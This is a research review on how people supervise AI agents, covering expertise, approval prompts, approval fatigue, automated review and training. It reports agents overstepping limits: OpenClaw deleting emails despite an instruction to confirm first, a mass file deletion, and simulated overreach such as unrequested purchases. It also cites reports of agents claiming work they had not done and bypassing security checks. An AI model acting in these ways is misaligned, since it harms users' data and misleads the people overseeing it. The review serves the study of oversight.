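None of this shows that amateurs are to blame. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that non-experts often made the apps RedAccess found, but an AI wrote that summary. Security Boulevard calls the builders developers. Professionals also make mistakes, at a rate per line of code similar to the rate Panko reports per spreadsheet cell. Ko and colleagues note that professionals are overconfident too, though less so as they gain experience.

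The scans did not include similar apps by professionals, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from inexperience, the AI model or the platform. A fair test would give the same brief, such as an app that stores students' records, to amateurs using AI and to professionals working with and without it, then run the same security checks on every finished app. Some of the amateurs' instructions should mention privacy and some should not, because a model may be able to protect the records but still leave them open unless asked to protect them.

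Of the studies here, the household study comes closest to a comparison that holds the task constant. When people misunderstood the rules and repaired them alone, they failed every time, but more than half succeeded when they could choose from repairs written by software. That software used formal logic and predates today's AI models, which are far better at programming. Current models very likely write safer code than most amateurs could write alone.

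But most of those amateurs would never have written the app without AI. The builder of a student app might instead have kept the names in a spreadsheet on a laptop. The spreadsheet could well have had errors, but strangers could not have opened it from the web.

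## Do experienced people supervise agents better?

People who had programmed before were only a little better than others at repairing household rules, and some got stuck looking for a loop. Experience may matter more with agents, but knowing the subject of the task and being used to agents are different kinds of experience and should be tested separately.

### A model that predicted its own formula

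In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied subject expertise by watching 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data-science task with the same agent. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes for the task, which the company had used to hire data scientists. Job candidates had several days but no AI.

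The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Data scientists normally train such a model on past records that show whether each person left. That outcome is the label, which the model learns to predict. This dataset had no labels, and participants were told so in the instructions. They had to invent a substitute and explain what people could and couldn't conclude from the resulting model.

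If someone simply pasted in the instructions, the agent tended to invent a label from certain columns, then train the model to predict it from those same columns, which made the result meaningless. Suppose the agent marks everyone who works long hours and rarely meets their manager as a leaver. A model trained on hours and meetings will rediscover that rule and may score above 90%, but it has learned nothing about who actually leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain the answer it is supposed to predict.

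Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model. Eleven of those models had label leakage, and none of the 11 people responsible noticed. The leakage affected four of the six experts' models and seven of the nine novices' models, so expertise did not help much. Still, the only two participants who showed that they understood the problem were data scientists.

Ma and colleagues also asked people about their own work, such as how they had constructed the label and which columns the model used. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but one of the eight experts got full marks and three scored zero. The low-scoring experts had left nearly everything to the agent. One senior data scientist handed the job to three subagents, didn't look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

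### Finished work that nobody understood

The novices' notebooks, which held their code and results, were about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts'. Two designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding. One of them had sent the agent only two prompts, first pasting in the task and then asking whether the result met the requirements. That check didn't reveal the leakage. The data scientist with full marks for understanding had completed only an eighth of the notebook.

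A manager who counted finished sections would have preferred the designers' work. The time limit probably exaggerates this trade-off, since with another day the expert might have finished and the designers could have asked a colleague to review their work. But much office work also has deadlines, and a busy reader has little reason to look further into a complete notebook with a high accuracy score.

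Novices also tended to overestimate their involvement. Before starting, participants rated on a five-point scale how involved they usually are when working with an agent, and the researchers later rated how involved each person had been. Seven of the 12 novices had claimed more involvement than the researchers saw, and none had claimed less. Experts were about right on average. The novices may have been describing work they knew better, but a supervisor who expects to stay involved may not do so on an unfamiliar task.

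The study had only 20 participants, all from one company, so a few different recruits could have changed these percentages a lot. Ma and colleagues present the results as hypotheses to test. Their measure of expertise relies on people's own ratings. It also mixes the two kinds of experience, because a quarter of the questions ask how often people use AI for data science.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much larger dataset of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Here too, sessions succeeded more often when people knew more about the subject. On coding tasks, however, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. These results may be compatible, because an accountant who wants a script to match invoices with payments knows what the script should do, even without knowing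 how to write it.

Anthropic counted a session as successful if the person achieved their goal and there was evidence of it, such as passing tests. That measure could miss the kind of mistake Ma and colleagues studied. A model with label leakage runs without errors and has high measured accuracy, and an app that exposes its users' records can pass all its maker's tests.

### The first hour with an agent

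People who often use chatbots can still find agents confusing. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people who had never used an agent, most of whom used chatbots often. Each participant did two tasks with Manus or Operator, commercial agents that could control a web browser. The tasks were planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT.

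The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and participants generally completed them and liked the agents. But they ran into five kinds of difficulty:

- They didn't know what the agent could do or how much to tell it.
- The agent expected trust it had not earned, for example by asking for account passwords.
- It did not adapt to how closely each person wanted to work with it.
- It produced too much text for people to follow.
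- It was bad at recognising when it was stuck.

Several of these problems occurred together when Operator needed users to log in to a slide-making website. It asked them to "take over", meaning they should enter their password and then hand back control. Some people thought they had to make the slides themselves. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent because it looked like a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many people couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong or what to do about it. Some blamed their own computer's security settings. A supervisor needs to know what normal progress looks like to step in at the right time.

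Some of this confusion, such as misunderstanding a "take over" button, would probably disappear with practice. Clearer labels and error messages could also prevent it, and later agents may get stuck less often. Shome and colleagues did not include experienced users, so their study can't show which difficulties last. The tasks also gave people little opportunity to do serious damage, so trouble making slides about bats is weak evidence about how someone would handle access to a company's files.

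### From approving to interrupting

The best evidence on what changes with practice comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%.

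Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

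That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people simply stop paying attention. But the figures describe users' habits, so they don't show whether experienced users stopped the right actions, how many harmful ones they missed, or whether less of their work went wrong. Someone might interrupt because the agent is about to overwrite a file, or only because it is slow. In a large sample of interruptions that Claude classified by reason, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

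An interruption may also come too late. The developer who lost 48,218 files had less than two minutes to react. Approving each command would have given the developer a chance to refuse the deletion before it ran, though people may not always use that chance.

Part of the increase in automatic approval may reflect people discovering the setting. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who tries the product. They may be professional programmers with good backups, for whom automatic approval is a reasonable choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that most plans now start in a mode with fewer interruptions, partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts. New users can therefore start by giving the agent much of the freedom that earlier users had to choose to give it.

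### Whether practice improves results

There is less evidence on whether experienced people get better results. In a March report on how people learn to use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points when comparing people on similar tasks, and about 4 after also accounting for country, type of use and choice of model.

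Practice may explain this, but people who sign up early may also differ from those who sign up later. People who got poor results may also have left before six months, which would make the remaining users look more skilled. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Most importantly, these were mainly chats, in which the user sees an answer before acting on it, so success in them doesn't show that someone is good at limiting what an agent can delete.

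*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to testing supervision. Its 36 participants worked on tasks in which the agent's work contained a silent defect, an obvious one or none. They resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who often delegated long jobs to agents did no better than those who seldom did, though a sample this small could miss a modest benefit from experience. The improvement between rounds suggests that people can get better at finding such defects, but regular use of agents may not teach them to, since people get no feedback about a defect that nobody finds.

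Supervising agents can still be demanding for experienced people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Developers also seem to improvise much of this work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes their oversight as ad hoc habits that keep changing, some of which begin while the developer is still configuring the agent.

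### The failures that are hardest to notice

Experienced users can learn only from the failures they find out about. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from online communities about AI. They used an automated classifier to identify 4,367 that described an agent handling a job in a way the user hadn't wanted. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds, including ignoring an instruction, reporting work the agent had not done, and continuing to run without making progress. The posts show what can go wrong but not how often, because people are more likely to write about something that annoyed or alarmed them.

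The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 people who used agents frequently. Each person rated five kinds of failure for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. People generally expected the more serious kinds to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control the most serious, with an average of 4.24 out of 5.

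These ratings measure what people expected to notice, not what they caught. Some may have rated a failure as serious because they thought they would miss it. The link is still a problem for anyone who relies on experience as a safeguard. Users see immediately when an agent flatters them, but if it switches off a security check to finish a job, the job may look normal. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated that failure said it had happened to them, which could mean that it is uncommon or that it had happened to some of the others without their knowing.

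In Mittal and colleagues' study of frequent users, people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. They were also more willing to delegate again, perhaps because they had learned that the failure was manageable. But the comparison is biased, because people can only report failures they noticed. Anyone who had missed the failure would have been grouped with those who only imagined it. The study also had no novices for comparison.

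The two groups also suggested different remedies. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards better instructions and more checking. One participant, for example, began stating the limits of each task explicitly and reading the actual changes instead of the agent's summary. Instructions are quick to change and often work, but only if the agent follows them.

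### An inbox deleted against instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, but to confirm with her before acting. An experienced user might recommend that kind of instruction, but OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote on social media that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

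Yue had already tried the same routine on a small test inbox, where it worked. She thought her real inbox was so large that the software had condensed the agent's record of the conversation to make room, and that her instruction had been lost in the process. The earlier success had made her more confident, but the test inbox was too small to reveal this problem.

Yue's case shows that an agent can fail to follow an instruction even when the person who gave it knows a great deal about AI. If the email account had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, the agent couldn't have deleted any, even after it lost the instruction. One case can't show that experts have as many accidents as other people, and Yue may have prevented a worse loss by realising quickly what was happening.

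### Separating the two kinds of experience

Subject knowledge seems to help people recognise a wrong method, provided they look at how the agent did the work. Practice with agents seems to make people quicker to delegate and more willing to interrupt, and it probably clears up much of a newcomer's confusion. There is little evidence that this practice helps them catch errors that look like good work, and neither kind of experience lets a supervisor stop an action they don't know about.

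Studies that include only experienced users can't show how much each kind of experience matters. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for instance, observed 19 developers chosen because they already knew both programming and agents. Comparing heavy users with newcomers isn't enough either, because people who enjoy using agents or are good at it will use them more.

An employer about to introduce agents could run a better test by randomly choosing half of its accountants and half of its recruiters to start six months before the others. Everyone would then supervise the same agent on two jobs, one in accounting and one in recruitment, using copies of real files and with enough time to check the work. Each job would contain a plausible error that only someone in that field would be likely to recognise, and a chance to give the agent access to a folder it didn't need.

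The researchers would compare each person's results on the two jobs to measure the value of knowing the subject. They would also compare early starters with late starters to measure the effect of six months' practice, so that people's own choices about how much to use agents wouldn't distort the result. The researchers would record which errors people caught, what access they granted, how much damage followed, and how often they approved or interrupted. If the early starters finished faster but missed just as many errors and granted more access, the employer would have good reason to keep its limits for experienced staff too.

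## Can people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it?

As people get used to an agent, many of them stop answering its approval prompts. These prompts became the standard safeguard because a builder only has to make the software pause, and the decision then goes to the person who knows what the task was for. Baude would surely have recognised his own syllabus if a prompt had named it. Refusing an action also prevents damage that a later check could only find. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes asking before every file change and command as "a safe default", though it means nobody can leave a long job running unattended.

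Agents differ in how often they ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Three, including Codex and Cursor, could change files in the project folder without asking, while the other three asked first. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Even frequent prompts protect users only if they refuse the harmful requests.

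### Seven things nobody asked the assistant to do

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The approval prompts used plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

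One group approved or denied every action. A second group used automated review, in which another model checked each action first and passed doubtful ones to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user, for every action (34 people) | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, then the user (44 people) | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
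| The user's own rules, then the user (35 people) | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The 54% is another measure of human judgement, because the reviewing model passed all seven overreach actions to the user, and people approved 46% of them. Having fewer prompts than the first group didn't make these people more cautious, at least over such a short session, even though they spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8.

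People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules only postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 133 (67%) of the 199 overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Their "allow" rules let through another 15, and their "never" rules blocked 31.

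It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. Those who most disliked an action could rule it out with "never", which left more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that can't explain the low blocking rate, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people felt they had already set limits. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the comparison, although the gap was slightly larger among the people assigned at random. The difference between the rules group and the automated review group is less certain, because it was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

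Choosing "ask" was reasonable for someone who didn't know what would come up that day. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked an airport ride that the task required. For private information, "never" would have blocked two actions that overreached and no useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them.

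Overreach can be welcome, however. In the group that reviewed everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might appreciate. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of overreach. People did distinguish between the actions, as only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Still, about a third approved permanently deleting a timesheet unrelated to the trip, though it wasn't their own timesheet.

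### One dangerous command in a coding session

People did far worse in a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

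The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that automated review would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Approval fatigue is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may instead be because people who click through quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue during the session also can't explain why five in six testers approved the command even near the start. They may have already developed a habit of approving without close attention in other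 work.

Developers describe the same habit. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing each request defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code.

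Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful either. In the same survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, though this doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

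Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that about half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Users approve 97% of the remaining prompts, which isn't alarming in itself because most requests are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. To review a plan, users judge whether the agent has understood what they want, which is easier than judging whether one command is safe.

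The comparison with automated review has some weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the test when it announced that automated review would become the default, a change that also lets customers hand over longer jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many harmless actions automated review would have blocked in the same sessions. The testers had little to lose because the files weren't theirs, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People guarding their own work would probably catch more than 14%, but nobody knows how much more.

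Automated review may also do worse on other actions, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach in an earlier Anthropic test. Even so, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to be due to these weaknesses alone.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had mostly chosen their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work. Also, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

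### Why one group caught four times as much as another

Two other tests help explain the difference between 60% and 14%. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an office assistant. The table gives the result for the 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt.

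| Test | Requests | Share that people should have refused | Share of those they refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wauters | Technical commands | About a third | 66% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | Everyday actions in plain words | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Office actions, briefly described | Half | 45% |
| Anthropic | Technical commands | One per session | 14% |

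Plain wording must have helped Yan's participants, since people can see that a lounge pass costs $25 without knowing how computers work. But technical wording can't fully explain the 14%, because players in the browser game also saw technical commands and caught 66% of the threats. Those players had chosen to play, and many were probably programmers, but so were many of Anthropic's testers.

The players also knew to look for threats, and about one command in three was one. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Yan's participants were somewhere in between. Nobody told them to look for overreach, but they had just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do. They also had at most 18 prompts to answer, too few to tire most people. So whether people expect danger and how often they meet it probably matter at least as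 much as the wording.

The seriousness of the actions has the opposite effect. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may have read the prompt and wanted the insurance, so the 60% probably understates how often people noticed the overreach. Few people would knowingly approve a clearly dangerous command, so the 14% mostly reflects people who didn't read the prompt, didn't understand it or didn't think the danger was real.

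People can also get a high catch rate by refusing nearly everything. In the browser game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Everyday use is more like the coding study than the game, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a week and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. In a year its user will see 10,400 requests, about ten of them dangerous. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with a conventional prompt took 16 seconds. At that pace, the user would spend about 47 hours a year on approvals. At the study's 45% catch rate, five or six of the ten dangerous requests would still get through, which helps explain why people stop reading the requests.

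### Prompts that show a command and leave out its effect

Some people read the prompt and still can't tell what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files or of flaws that would let them. They judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, there was a prompt but it told the user too little to make an informed choice. (A few cases involved both.)

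In one harmless example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that kind of editing command in future. Both programmers and novices would have learned more from the sentence "Change one word in this file, which is outside your project folder."

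The reports show that careful reading isn't enough when the prompt names a command but not the files it will change. They don't show how often approval fails, because most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults and don't file reports about deletions they refused.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much better information helps by giving each group of 20 volunteers a different prompt:

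- With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action, they approved 43%.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well, they approved 33%.
- With the same facts rearranged to spell out the consequences of approving, they approved 24%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The last step, from 33% to 24%, could be due to chance in groups this small. With the fullest version, people took about 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as with the short description, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86% compared with 92%). Requiring that much reading before every action would be impractical, but it might be reasonable before a payment or a permanent deletion.

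People approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests even when the consequences were spelled out. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, and people would probably have missed a larger share if unsafe requests had been rare.

### A better display that made people surer of wrong answers

Reviewing finished work raises a similar problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web. In their first study, one participant wanted garlic puffs and fries added to a pizza order. The agent logged that all three items were in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two.

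The researchers then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both this display and the ordinary one to judge whether the agent's answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong.

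People correctly judged 73% of answers with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. With the new display, they identified wrong answers in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display.

The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's reasoning, so they also ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly judged to be met. One participant said that because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, "I feel the results are correct." A novice could easily reason the same way, since a sensible plan is much easier to recognise than a mistake in carrying it out.

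With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a real improvement in accuracy. Participants could also do the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden some of the new display's advantage. In ordinary work, few people would spend nearly four minutes checking a low-stakes answer.

The finding fits *Looks Fine to Me*, in which participants were about equally confident on every task, although they found many more defects in some tasks than in others. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. A display can't make up for that missing evidence if it only repeats the agent's account of its work. Hossain and colleagues tested consequence statements that came from a separate record of what the agent had done, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with these statements than with the plain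 log. But the statements were all correct, and the researchers say the next study should include wrong ones to see whether people notice.

### Testing people on their own work

None of these experiments showed a rare, serious request to novices who had something of their own to lose. A field study could do this with several hundred office workers who already use an agent for their own email and files. They would agree in advance to receive fake requests that did nothing if approved, at some point in the next six months. Some would overreach mildly and others would be serious, such as a request to delete a folder of current work.

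The researchers would randomly vary whether prompts show the technical command or state its effect in plain words, whether the agent asks about every action or only those that are costly or hard to undo, and whether the false requests come every week or every two months. Frequent tests may keep people more alert than ordinary use does, so the group with rare tests would give the better estimate of everyday performance.

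An automated system would review the same requests, and the workers would not see its decisions. The researchers would also count how many harmless actions the workers and the system each refused, how long people spent on the prompts, and how many people turned the prompts off.

If workers who got a few plainly worded prompts refused most of the rare, serious requests, builders would have good reason to keep asking for their approval. If those workers approved most of those requests, builders shouldn't rely on a prompt as the last protection against actions that can't be undone. If only the workers with weekly tests did well, employers could consider running such tests permanently, as they do fire drills.

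## Does training change how people supervise?

A course might teach people to refuse harmful requests more often, but no published trial seems to have tested this by training a random half of its participants and then recording what they all let an agent do. The closest experiments involve chatbots, which give advice that users must act on themselves.

### What courses on AI have changed

In one of the more encouraging studies, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 76 pupils at a French middle school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice at judging answers and rewriting prompts. Two days later, these pupils and 40 who had not taken the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop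 accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for the others. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers were also modestly better.

The school assigned whole classes to the two groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and nobody retested the pupils later. Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge didn't reliably predict what they did, which is a reason not to judge a course by a questionnaire.

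A shorter lesson seems to have made students warier of ChatGPT without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained its limits, how it works and how to use it. The students then solved eight puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19% for the others. Counting both kinds of mistake, they made the wrong choice on about 43% of the puzzles, compared with about 38% for the others.

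Training can also make people rely on AI when they shouldn't. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested more than 700 management consultants. Mollick, who makes the case for management skill, was one of the researchers. Some consultants had GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, and some of those also got an overview of how to use it. Somers, in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity*, reports that on a task GPT-4 could do well, consultants with GPT-4 alone beat those without AI by 38%, and those who also had the overview beat them by 42.5%. On a task designed so that GPT-4 would make an error, GPT-4 alone lowered performance by 13 percentage points, and GPT-4 with the overview lowered it by 24. Somers gives no margin of error for the gap between 13 and 24, so the result is a reason for caution about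 training but not a reliable estimate of its effect.

Much longer courses still leave people vulnerable to AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for doctors whose suggestions had no errors. The trial didn't include untrained doctors, so it can't show how much worse they would have done.

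Two other experiments found partial benefits. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch a video about the history of AI or to role-play a language model being trained. An AI then tried to persuade each person to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated cause or book a particular hotel. The role-players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, but the test took place in the same session as the training, and resisting persuasion is only a small part of supervising an agent. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that teaching people about AI and prompting made a chatbot less likely to repeat their wrong answers, although their mistakes still spread into its advice.

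Warnings shown while people check an AI's work also have limits. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in an AI's analyses of sales data. Every task included a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers would earn a bonus. Even so, the ten people in the first survey often missed serious flaws. For example, most didn't notice that the AI had explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, though holiday sales are basic knowledge in marketing.

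Every participant got the warning, so the study can't show whether it helped. Changing the layout of the explanation did help people notice one flaw. The AI was supposed to test prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the explanation was in paragraphs, and eight of nine noticed when it was in separate steps. When each step also listed technical alternatives, only four of nine noticed.

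### Phishing drills in a hospital

Many employers already send their staff fake versions of one dangerous request, the phishing email, which tries to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Anyone who clicks sees a page of advice. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months of these drills in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking.

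On average, the training groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of people fell for a fake message about an Outlook password, but 31% fell for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

Training greatly reduced clicks on some emails. For a message about a compromised login account, the click rate was 3.4% in the control group and about 1.1% in the training groups. All the groups clicked on the vacation message at about the same rate, perhaps because it looked like ordinary office news. That doesn't explain why training also made little difference for the message about an Outlook password.

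Part of the trouble is that few people took the training. Only those who clicked on an email saw a training page, over half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw one but didn't finish it. They may have learned something from the lesson, or they may have been more careful to begin with.

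The hospital also required a separate security course every year. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people scored better on security quizzes right after training, but the gain disappeared within one to five months.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an even longer trial, followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training may backfire. People sent to a voluntary training page after clicking on a test phishing email later failed more often than those who were not. A later, smaller study by the same group found a slight benefit from training, but an email warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well. Training may therefore help mostly by reminding people that phishing exists.

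### Months of help for managers

Training has done more for people who manage other people. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013, *Does Management Matter?*) ran a randomized trial with large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months helping some plants introduce routines such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity in those plants rose by 17% in the first year. Nine years after the experiment, those plants had dropped about half of the new practices but still used far more of them than the comparison plants (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020, *Do Management Interventions Last?*).

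The trial covered only 17 firms, and months of on-site consulting is much more intensive than a short course. *On the Allocation and Impacts of Managerial Training* (Adhvaryu, Murathanoglu and Nyshadham, 2023) reports a trial of something closer to a short course, at an Indian garment maker. Production line supervisors were randomly given access to training in soft skills, such as communication, after middle managers had ranked them by who should get it first. Productivity rose by 12% among low-ranked supervisors but did not rise among high-ranked ones, so an employer that trains only the supervisors its managers favour could easily conclude that the training doesn't work.

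### Letting new drivers out in stages

Under graduated licensing, new drivers first drive with an experienced adult, then alone but with limits on night driving and young passengers, and then without restrictions. In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared US states over two decades and found that strong programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers, but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. Some of the danger may have moved to the age at which the limits end.

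Most of the benefit of graduated driver licensing seems to come from keeping teenagers off the road. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010) concluded in *Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure* that the laws prevented crashes by reducing how much teenagers drove, especially at night, and did not make them better drivers. Roberts and Kwan (2001) reviewed randomized trials of school driver education involving nearly 18,000 students and found no evidence that it reduced crashes, though it did lead students to get their licences earlier.

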